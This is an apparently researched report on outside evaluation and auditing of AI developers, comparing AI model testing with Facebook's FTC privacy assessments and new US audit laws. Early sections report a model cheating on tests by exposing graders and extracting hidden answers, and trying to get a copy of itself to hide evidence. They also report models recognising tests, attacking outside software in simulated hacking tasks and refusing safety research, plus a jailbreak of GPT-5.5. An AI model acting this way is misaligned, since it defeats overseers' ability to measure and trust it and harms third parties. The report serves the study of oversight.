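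With GPT-5.6 Sol, a single scoring decision mattered far more. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested on the same harness. It calculated the horizon in three ways from one set of runs:

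| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and none of the three treatments is obviously right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure credits only honest work, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. Counting it as a success credits the model with software skills it did not show, although finding the exploit took some skill. Discarding the attempts is less neutral than it looks, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model this capable. The interval therefore runs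 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it was less independent than an outsider would think if they assumed it came from METR's own measurement.

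Direct testing therefore replaces some of the company's judgments with the evaluator's, and readers need to see the evaluator's judgments too. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure, Sol would have looked roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, according to Transformer's comparison. The standard method also works only if METR catches the cheating, because any exploit it misses counts as a success. METR suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so evaluators need to disclose that wording as well. In July 2026, AISI also reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

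OpenAI's legal and communications teams also had to approve METR's post, and the company could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR relied on an informal understanding about the purpose of this check, as it had in its first review for Anthropic, and again reported no change to its conclusions or tone. It still warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

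### Models that recognise a test

METR found the cheating reassuring in one respect. Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI had noticed other incidents and told METR about them, which suggested the company would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR had specific reasons for this concern. In some of the incidents, Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour, and in METR's own tests it reasoned a good deal about the test environment.

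Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises a test, which may make it behave differently than in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could recognise tests, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read transcripts and answered up to five questions about them, such as whether the exchange probably came from a benchmark or a real product.

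Li and colleagues scored the answers by AUROC, which is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real exchange. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its other models in the study, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall.

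These scores measure how well models recognize a test when asked outright. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted, but this assumes that the models answered honestly. The real exchanges came from public collections, which may differ from the traffic a company sees. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues found that the choice of model that wrote the real exchange accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. Some of what looks like test recognition may therefore be a reaction to writing style, and the range of 0.76 to 0.89 is not corrected for this.

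Researchers can also look for evaluation awareness without asking the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In all six models examined, it could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This does not prove that the models use the information. Li and colleagues cite experiments that provide stronger evidence that they do. When researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

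Testers can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's runs at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's runs at the same setting. At the highest setting, the figure for Astra was 50.6%. However, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and Astra has unusual control over what it writes there. When OpenAI tested whether models would follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%, for reasoning of similar length.

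How much a model's ability to recognise tests weakens a clean result depends on the share of runs in which it does so. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate m when it does not recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises the test in a share a of the runs, the tester will observe a rate of m(1 − a). When a is one half, the tester observes half the true rate and can compensate by doing twice as many runs. But if something in the scenario reveals the test every time, a is 1 and extra runs don't help.

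In the label task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs and Sol in 36 of 100. If awareness of being tested were the only reason for the drop, Astra would have had to recognise the test in about 99.5% of its runs. That is roughly twice the share of runs across Apollo's tests in which its reasoning mentioned a test. Awareness is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless Astra recognised most tests without writing so. Apollo was more cautious and did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because awareness was high and the testing period was short.

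Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked open-source software projects that were not part of the challenge. That fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, sometimes correctly pointing out flaws in it. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is simulated, the result is weak evidence of how it would behave in real use. AISI could not yet tell whether this was the case, and it noted that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before breaking the rules.

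### A pre-release test of Claude Opus 4.5

AISI has tried to make its tests harder for models to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how it tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and three other models. AISI wanted to know whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research, such as work meant to make future models less inclined to protect themselves. Another AI model played the user and generated the computer system's responses. AISI had the full chain of thought for the three Anthropic models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5.

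AISI found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a small number of runs, but people checked a sample of these and judged every one a false alarm. The pre-release Opus 4.5 and the earlier Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, usually because they objected to its aim. Sonnet 4.5 also refused outside the tests, when AISI's researchers asked it to help format descriptions of the scenarios for the study.

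To check how realistic the simulation was, Souly and colleagues took records of AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and ran the same tasks in the simulated environment. They asked the models which version came from a test. Most did worse than chance, and the best, Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise as tests, because they were more sensitive than anything in the staff records.

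Better simulation can't entirely solve this, because a request to reduce a model's independence is suspicious in itself. Souly and colleagues argue that the results could still be representative if models face the same requests in real use, because the models would suspect a test there as well. This argument is reasonable for a model's first reaction but less convincing for a long project, in which the model might see its work take effect and stop suspecting a test.

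When it could reason first, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned this, but AISI could not read its reasoning, so the result does not show that GPT-5 was less suspicious. AISI also acknowledged that its tests might miss a model that sabotages research only when confident of getting away with it. The study is evidence that Opus 4.5 did not readily sabotage research in these scenarios, but weaker evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

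### What testing leaves unknown about the company

A company can build more realistic tests than an outsider can, because it has records of real work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and let Astra take the last step in each. An AI judge mistook the replayed version for the original 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Monitoring software flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's. Without such records, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of the method and the result.

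Testing a model reveals even less about how the company uses it. OpenAI reports that it encrypts Astra's files, monitors all internal work in which the model uses tools, and can call on staff to stop that work. Apollo and AISI could have run the model for months without learning whether any of this was true. METR similarly said of Sol that ordinary pre-release testing could not rule out that models were just getting better at evading a company's monitoring, because ruling this out requires deep access to internal systems.

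A test result also doesn't determine what the company does next. The UK government says that AISI's findings help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", but the public rarely learns how much the findings influenced a decision. OpenAI released Astra although Apollo considered its own results weak evidence. OpenAI explained its confidence by citing its alignment tests as a whole. Apollo's tests can't settle whether the release was a sound decision.

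Even when a company responds, outsiders may not know whether the response worked. According to Digital Today, a South Korean news site, testers found a way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in about six hours and got dangerous answers to every malicious prompt they had prepared. OpenAI then applied a fix, but a configuration problem prevented a final check of whether it worked.

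## Facebook's privacy assessments under its FTC order

A control inspection can check the kind of claims OpenAI makes about how it protects and monitors Astra. Facebook's privacy controls went through several such inspections in the 2010s. One produced a clean report covering a period in which executives had learned of a serious misuse of users' data.

In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, accused Facebook of deceiving users about, among other things, how much of their information third-party apps could get. Under a settlement finalised in 2012, Facebook had to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and have an independent professional assess it every two years. Officials expected a lot of these assessments, according to Megan Gray's *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018). One said the FTC did not want an auditor who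 would "just rubber stamp" a company's procedures. The agency also told a human rights group that the auditor would have to certify that Facebook's controls had adequately protected users' information.

### How PwC tested the controls

Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC as its assessor, according to the Daily Herald. The first assessment covered the 180 days up to February 2013. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2013) described 15 weeks of work at its headquarters and more than 65 in-person meetings.

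Facebook's management described its privacy programme in a set of general statements, called assertions, and listed the specific controls that supported them. By 2015 there were nine assertions and 61 controls, according to Facebook (2015). PwC then tested the controls by asking staff about them, watching them in use and inspecting records, and gave an opinion on whether the controls had worked. For example, Facebook added a control in 2015 for judging how the companies it bought affected its privacy programme, and PwC tested Facebook's process for doing this.

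PwC could also comment on the design of a control, which goes slightly beyond a pure control inspection, and Facebook's 2013 letter mentions areas where design could improve. But for its overall opinion, PwC measured the programme against a standard that Facebook's managers had written.

### The clean report and Cambridge Analytica

PwC's *Independent Assessor's Report on Facebook's Privacy Program* (2018) covers the two years to 11 February 2017. PwC finished it in April 2017, and a redacted copy became public a year later, after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request. PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that they protected users' information. PwC based this opinion on the privacy programme as Facebook's management described it, and did not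 examine whether Facebook had complied with privacy law.

When the period PwC was assessing ended, Facebook's executives had known for about 14 months that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. An app developer had collected the data in 2014 and passed it on, and Facebook found out in late 2015, according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018). CBS News reports Mark Zuckerberg's testimony that executives became aware of the misuse in December 2015. Facebook did not tell the affected users at the time.

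People inside the company had seen the general danger even earlier. Gray cites a former employee who said he tried and failed in 2011 and 2012 to persuade senior executives to use Facebook's contractual right to audit outside developers.

### Coverage, detection or disclosure

The Cambridge Analytica affair could be missing from PwC's report for any of three reasons. The most obvious is the assessment's coverage. The data was misused outside Facebook, after a developer had obtained it. Tests of Facebook's procedures would have revealed this only if one of the procedures was to check what developers did with the data. If management had not listed such a control, PwC could have tested every listed control perfectly and still missed the misuse.

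If there was such a control, the assessment may have failed to detect the problem. PwC relied heavily on what Facebook's staff said and showed it, and both CBS News and the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018) noted that the public copy does not make clear whether the company told PwC about Cambridge Analytica. PwC may instead have known about the matter and discussed it in a passage that outsiders can't read, since more than half of the 54 pages are fully redacted. In that case, redaction kept the finding from the public, though PwC must also have judged it too minor to change its opinion.

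The documents do not show which explanation is right. The opinion relied on management's assertions, so a gap in coverage is plausible, but PwC had previously examined Facebook's oversight of at least some outside companies. In its first assessment, PwC tested Facebook's partnerships with Microsoft and the maker of BlackBerry phones, which gave these companies access to users' data. Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018) reports that PwC found "limited evidence" that Facebook had checked whether these companies followed its rules on data use.

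The device-maker finding is a much clearer failure of disclosure. PwC found and recorded the problem when it examined the partnerships in 2013, but the public learned of it only in 2018, through a letter from Facebook to Senator Ron Wyden. TheWrap's *Facebook Failed to Monitor How Device Makers Accessed User Data* reports that the device makers had access to personal data on hundreds of millions of people. If the finding had come out in 2013, users and journalists could have asked whether Facebook supervised app developers any better.

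There was also a gap in the coverage of companies that Facebook had bought. After the 2013–2015 assessment, the FTC wrote to Facebook to ask how far PwC had examined these acquisitions. PwC replied that it had left out affiliates that still operated independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls. It addressed this reply to Facebook, which it called "our client", and left Facebook to forward it. In 2017 the FTC had to ask a similar question about the next assessment. A member of the public with a redacted copy had little chance of learning what PwC had covered, since even the FTC had to ask.

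In the earlier invented example, a clean control inspection lowered the chance of a weakness from 30% to 4.1% if the listed controls would cover it, and left the chance at 30% if they would not. An outsider who can't see the list and considers the two cases equally likely would put the chance at 19.1%. She loses most of the reassurance, even though the inspector found everything it should have and withheld nothing.

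### Why Gray objected to calling it an audit

PwC's work was an attestation, in which an auditor gives an opinion on a statement made by someone else. An attestation is formally a type of audit, so Gray's complaint is about more than the name. Under this model the company's management chooses the criteria, and the result can be circular. Managers assert that they have a reasonable privacy programme, and the assessor relies on that assertion to certify that they do. Gray quotes a security expert who compared a similar certification to an athlete designing his own high-jump bar and a judge confirming that he cleared it. According to IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy*, PwC appeared to concede to the *New York Times* that the assessed company sets the standard.

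Even a check against a company's own rules can be more or less demanding. Another expert Gray quotes gives the example of a rule against weak passwords. A lenient reviewer confirms that the company has written the rule down, while a stricter one tries to create an account with a weak password to see whether the system refuses it. PwC did more than look for written rules, but Gray warns that auditors' terms can make modest work sound rigorous. For instance, a "test" by inquiry may consist of asking employees whether management's assertion is true.

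Gray also writes that the Facebook and Google assessments seemed to lack a map of what personal information the company collected, where it went and who received it. She considers it practically impossible to evaluate a privacy programme without one. A map for Facebook would at least have had to show users' data going to app developers. The assessments also did not seem to check whether users understood what they had agreed to, or whether the companies had kept the privacy promises their executives made in public. Gray points out that the FTC's privacy cases usually arise from problems a company has overlooked or not properly disclosed, which its managers are unlikely to include in their assertions.

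Some of these gaps may not have been real, because Gray had only the redacted copies, and some of the missing work may have been in the redacted parts. She also had some stake in the subject, since according to IAPP she had worked at the FTC and then moved to DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes with Google. However, her central point does not depend on the redacted parts, because PwC stated in its published opinion that it relied on management's assertion.

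She did not think attestations were bound to fail. An attestation with enough detail would, in her view, look very much like a full audit. The profession's standards also require the criteria to include anything that could change the conclusion, which gave the FTC grounds to demand better reports. For example, it could have insisted on published privacy principles instead of criteria written by Facebook.

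### The case for a limited question

PwC can fairly say that it answered the limited question it was given. It told readers what its opinion rested on and what it had not examined. "Reasonable assurance" does not mean certainty, and a dishonest developer can misuse a company's data even when the company follows sensible procedures. An inspector who had to guarantee that nothing had gone wrong would have to investigate everything, at a cost few companies or regulators would accept. A limited question is also practical, because a company that has promised to do 61 things can't easily dispute a finding that it failed to do one of them.

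This defence of PwC's competence holds if nobody had told it about Cambridge Analytica and no control on its list should have revealed the misuse. The defence is weaker for the published report, because outsiders could not see most of the question PwC was answering. The opinion that privacy controls protected users' information reads like a judgement on privacy at Facebook, but it meant only that the controls management had described were working.

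Gray cites a 2015 dissent in a case against LifeLock, in which even an FTC commissioner argued that the agency should not fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it. AI developers also write the safety frameworks they might be inspected against, so a clean inspection could easily be mistaken for proof that a developer's safety practices are adequate.

### What changed under the 2019 order

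Facebook and the FTC agreed to a new order in 2019, which took effect in April 2020. Facebook still proposed the assessor, but the FTC, the Department of Justice and a new privacy committee of independent board members had to approve its choice. Engadget describes PwC, the previous assessor, as government-approved too, so the new order mostly tightened an existing practice. The new assessor was Protiviti, a consulting firm.

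The assessor's task changed more, because the new order required it to identify gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, which it could not do just by confirming management's assertions. The FTC also wrote part of the standard itself, so Facebook's managers could no longer leave the supervision of outside app developers out of it. According to the FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause*, Facebook had to make these developers certify every year what they used people's data for, cut off those that failed to do so, and check their compliance with its terms through reviews, scans and regular tests.

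More people with power over Facebook also received the results. According to Gray, the earlier order had required the company to hand over its biennial assessments only when the FTC asked. Protti (2021) wrote in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* that Facebook had sent the first new report to the FTC, the Department of Justice and the board's privacy committee. The assessor also met the committee four times in six months. Gray had wanted the FTC to hire and direct assessors at the company's expense, but the new arrangement did not go that far. Protiviti (2021) addressed its report to Michel Protti, the Facebook executive in charge of the privacy programme.

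The first report under the new order was far less reassuring than PwC's. It was more than 230 pages long and covered the six months from 25 October 2020. MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* reports that Protiviti considered the redesigned programme "appropriately comprehensive" but found that "substantial additional work is required". In its covering letter, Facebook (2021) named three areas for improvement: the independence of the privacy team's oversight, the documentation of risks and controls, and the use of automated tools.

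Outsiders therefore learned that the programme had serious gaps, but little about what they were. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* reports that the public version withheld the full explanation. Even the figures in Facebook's letter for how much work the assessor had done were blacked out. It is also hard to credit the greater candour to any one change, because the assessor, its duties and the programme all changed at once. An assessor would also expect to find more gaps in a programme that was only six months old.

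In May 2023 the FTC accused Facebook, by then renamed Meta, of not adequately protecting people's privacy, and proposed stricter terms. Both sides used Protiviti's report. In *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023), Meta quoted the report's favourable phrases as evidence of compliance, and complained that the FTC was relying on an assessment of just the first six months of a 20-year agreement. It added that the next assessment had already taken more than 200,000 audit hours. Most pages of the FTC's findings are blank in the public version, so readers could not check either account against the evidence.

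The readable pages describe one fault that the assessments did not have to find, because Facebook had already found it. In April 2018 Facebook had promised to stop giving apps new data about people who had not used them for 90 days, but a coding error let some apps keep receiving non-public information. A Facebook engineer noticed the error on 16 June 2020, four months before the period Protiviti assessed began, and Facebook told the FTC within two weeks. Gray had warned in 2018 that companies under FTC orders had little incentive to report their own failures, because outsiders often never discover the misuse of data. Facebook did report this failure, and the FTC later used it as part of its case for stricter terms.

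## Checking AI developers against their own safety frameworks

Third parties are beginning to check AI developers against their own safety frameworks, much as PwC assessed Facebook's privacy programme. In a compliance review, a third party assesses whether a developer does what it promised in its framework. This is a form of control inspection, because the reviewer takes the promises as given. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its implementation are enough to control the risks.

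By May 2025, 12 companies had published safety frameworks, and two of them, Anthropic and the Emirati technology group G42, had promised to commission compliance reviews. Since then, Illinois has made yearly audits mandatory starting in 2028, and the leaders of six American technology companies have signed a White House pledge that includes outside assessments.

### Six choices in designing a review

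Homewood and colleagues wrote mainly for companies considering a voluntary review. They divide the design of a review into six questions and suggest three levels of ambition for each. A company can choose the level for each question separately.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the review? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm with an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm with experts in several fields |
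| What can the reviewer see? | High-level records, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Those records, internal process documents and staff interviews | All of these, plus daily operations and technical systems |
| How does the reviewer judge compliance? | Against the framework's text as it stands | Against a short list of controls | Against a detailed list of controls |
| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for selected parties | A summary, with detailed results for selected parties |
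| What must wait if the company fails? | Nothing | Certain actions, until it complies in a few key areas | Certain actions, until it complies in more key areas |
| When does the review happen? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) highly for compliance experience, public reputation and handling of secrets, but consider their knowledge of frontier AI very limited. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research have that knowledge but had never done a compliance review, so the researchers suggest pairing the two kinds of firm. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements and may give reputation too much weight. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean peer review, and PwC's reputation did not help outsiders work out what it had examined at Facebook.

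The reviewer's access probably matters more than which firm does the review. With only organisation charts, board minutes and interviews with executives, a reviewer can learn that a company intends to test its models, but not much about whether it did. With approval emails and request tickets, the reviewer can trace a particular decision. To see how staff work, the reviewer has to interview them or follow a task from start to finish, and can then check what they say against system logs. Each extra kind of access makes the findings more reliable and gives the reviewer more secrets to protect.

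Frameworks are often too general to check directly, so Homewood and colleagues recommend breaking them down into controls. In one of their examples, the objective is to keep a model's safety case (the argument that the model is safe enough) accurate after release. Five yes-or-no controls support this objective, including naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing possible threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. A company could pass all five and still have an inaccurate safety case.

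The company or a firm it hires would write the controls before the review, and the reviewer would then test a random set for each objective. The company under review would therefore help decide what counts as passing, a weakness Gray criticised in Facebook's assessments. Alternatively, the reviewer could grade how well developed each process is on a five-level scale. For a promise to forecast when models will become dangerous, a company at the lowest level makes few or no forecasts, while one at the highest consistently predicts as well as the best human forecasters. The scale measures quality as well as compliance. Homewood and colleagues leave this grading out of their three levels because it probably goes further than a compliance review needs to.

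Even their comprehensive option gives the public only a summary. They compare the minimalist option to security certificates, which technology companies advertise while keeping the audit reports confidential. Similarly, a nuclear power plant can announce that the industry's international association has reviewed it, but the findings stay private. If a developer says only that a review happened, outsiders learn nothing about any weaknesses it found.

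None of the three levels requires a company to fix every failure before it releases a model. Homewood and colleagues also allow the company to act only on the findings it agrees with, which greatly weakens the threat of a delay. They note that staff may behave better when they know a review is coming. A review before each major release would encourage that behaviour when it is most useful, though companies are likely to resist anything that could delay a release.

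### Benefits and costs

Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to make developers follow their frameworks more closely. They cite research from other fields showing that employees performed better when they expected an audit, and evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. A board of directors would also get information that does not come from the executives it supervises.

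Reviews might also reduce the pressure to compromise on safety. Some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released. If each company had evidence that its rivals were keeping their safety commitments, it would have less reason to relax its own.

The most obvious drawbacks of a third-party review are fees, staff time and the risk of leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A company can reduce the risk by recording which files each reviewer opens or letting reviewers read the most sensitive documents only on its premises.

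A reviewer can also wrongly find a company compliant, perhaps to keep a large client, and leave everyone less worried than they should be. Employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation or their pay depends on a successful release. Private interviews and whistleblower protections would help. Nearly all the evidence for these benefits and drawbacks comes from other industries, so it is a better guide to what to watch for in AI than to how large each effect will be.

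### Checking a promise to test before release

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test every model for dangerous capabilities before release, and to add safeguards if any score passes a set threshold.

An inspector would start by finding the written procedure. It should name the tests, the people who run them and the person who can approve a release. It also has to define what counts as a release. If only models with a new name count, the company could heavily retrain an old model and give it to customers untested without breaking the rule. Staff may also use a model inside the company for months before any release.

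The inspector then checks whether people followed the procedure. She needs a complete list of releases, preferably from the systems that deliver models to customers, because a list from the testing team would include only the models that team had tested. For each release in her sample, she compares the date of the test results with the release date and looks for approval by someone with the authority to give it. She also confirms that the version tested was the version released, since outside evaluators often get an earlier version, as Apollo did with OpenAI's Astra.

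The company may have released an urgent fix and tested it the following week. The inspector would ask whether the framework allows this exception, who approved it, whether anyone recorded the reason and whether the tests took place. If the answers are satisfactory, she may count the release as compliant. Her report should still give the number of exceptions, because a company that used its exception clause for four of ten releases would have broken no rule but would have tested only six models before release.

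A developer could pass the inspection even if its tests were useless. It is not the inspector's job to ask whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon, whether the model recognised that it was being tested, whether the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model, or whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

Anthropic's survey of 16 employees shows both a weakness and a strength of checking developers against their own frameworks. An inspector who checked only that the company had run the survey would have had no reason to object to how its questions were worded. But if she had compared the published result with the answers on file, she might well have caught the miscount that METR at first missed.

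### How much a clean sample proves

An inspector usually checks only a sample of cases. Let f be the share of cases in which the company breaks the rule. If the inspector picks n cases at random and would recognise any failure, the probability that she finds none is (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true failure rate were any higher than this, a sample with no failures would turn up less than 5% of the time.

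| Cases checked, with no failures found | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

An AI developer may release only a handful of major models in a year, so a reviewer has far fewer cases to check than a bank's auditor, who can sample hundreds of loans. Even if a reviewer finds no failures in six releases, the procedure could still fail almost two times in five.

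If the company made only six releases and the inspector checked them all, she knows that none of those six broke the rule. The 39% then describes how unreliable the procedure might be, which matters for the next release. If the company made eight releases, one of them without testing, and she checked six at random, she would have a 25% chance of missing the untested one. With numbers this small, she should check every release.

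She could try to get a larger sample by counting individual tests, but the formula is valid only if failures are independent of one another. Six releases with five tests each produce 30 records, which would seem to lower the bound to 9.5%. However, a company in a hurry may skip all five tests for the same model, in which case she learns little more from the 30 records than from the six releases.

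The bound also rises if the inspector misses some failures. If she recognises only 90% of them, she has to divide the bound by 0.9, which raises it to 10.6% for 30 cases and 44% for six.

Inspectors can draw much larger samples from controls that run continuously, such as filters on users' conversations. But if the filters are off for one group that accounts for 1% of conversations, a random sample of 30 conversations will miss the problem 74% of the time. An inspector who tested a few conversations from every group of users would be much more likely to notice a gap like the one in Anthropic's bioweapon filters.

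### Illinois's compulsory audits

The laws and pledges of 2026 differ in what a reviewer is supposed to examine, and even more in who gets to see the findings.

| Instrument | What the outside reviewer examines | Who receives the result | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework, and internal controls | The developer, then the state and the public with redactions | Signed; audits start in 2028 |
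| California SB 813 | Left open; no developer has to have a review | No duty to publish findings about a developer | Signed; state criteria for reviewers due by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Sets rules for auditors without requiring any audit | The audited company | Signed; register of auditors due by 2029 |
| White House accord | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | A committee of the company's board | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 |
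| Anthropic's yearly compliance review | Whether the company followed its main procedural commitments | No promise to publish | The company's own commitment |

Illinois, California and New York have broadly similar laws on frontier AI, but only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It adds that New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, which the state dropped after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

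Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the audit rules for developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. From January 2028, these companies must publish a framework and comply with it. It must describe how they approach ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risks of using models inside the company.

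The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describes any material deviation, with the reasons for it. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out their duties. This gives the auditor some room to criticise how a company organises its safety work, but the law does not require an opinion on whether the company's thresholds are low enough or its tests good enough. Developers must describe how they review whether their own safeguards are adequate, and the auditor can check that they carried out the review.

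The law gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. However, the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are understandable for information that a thief or rival would want, but they could also make it hard for an auditor to compare hundreds of records or defend a finding later.

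The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe their methods and the kind of information they reviewed. If these parts aren't redacted, outsiders can judge what the audit covered much better than readers of PwC's reports on Facebook could.

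The developer redacts the report itself. It can remove whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and has to explain the removals as far as it safely can. The Act gives even the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency access only "with redactions", so the state may struggle to tell whether a company has removed a trade secret or an embarrassing failure. If either office obtains an unredacted copy, the public cannot get it through a freedom of information request.

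According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a member of the public who suspects a violation cannot sue. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other.

Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* lists SB 315 among the laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits begin. Congress could still intervene. Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) describes a draft federal bill, made public in June, that would for three years stop states from passing or enforcing laws that "specifically regulate the development" of AI models. Whether an audit of a company's procedures counts as regulating development is debatable. In CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, Pritzker asks the incoming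 Congress to build on the states' laws without overriding them.

### California, the White House and Europe

California's two laws, both signed on 9 September 2026, mainly concern the reviewers. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one. Each organisation must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but not on what it found at any company.

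Developers have some reason to volunteer for audits. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its AI, a court can treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. This could make audits more common, but it gives developers more reason to get an audit than to make sure it is done well. SB 813 does at least allow broad reviews, because the state will choose the reviewing organisations for their ability to assess risk and does not limit them to checking compliance.

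Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. The question is reasonable, though she has an interest in the answer because she runs a company that sells AI assurance services. California's AB 1405 partly answers it. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), starting in January 2029, auditors will have to register with the state before offering audits covered by the law. They must meet independence standards, and anyone will be able to report a registered auditor for misconduct. The auditor gives its report to the audited company, and the digest mentions no duty to publish it.

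President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. As quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

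The outside assessor checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", and the company decides what they are meant to do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, though they agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the commitments should give people more confidence in AI. But the companies promised reports to their boards, not to the public. The accord leaves open whether its steps will become law. A new federal task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the start of February 2027.

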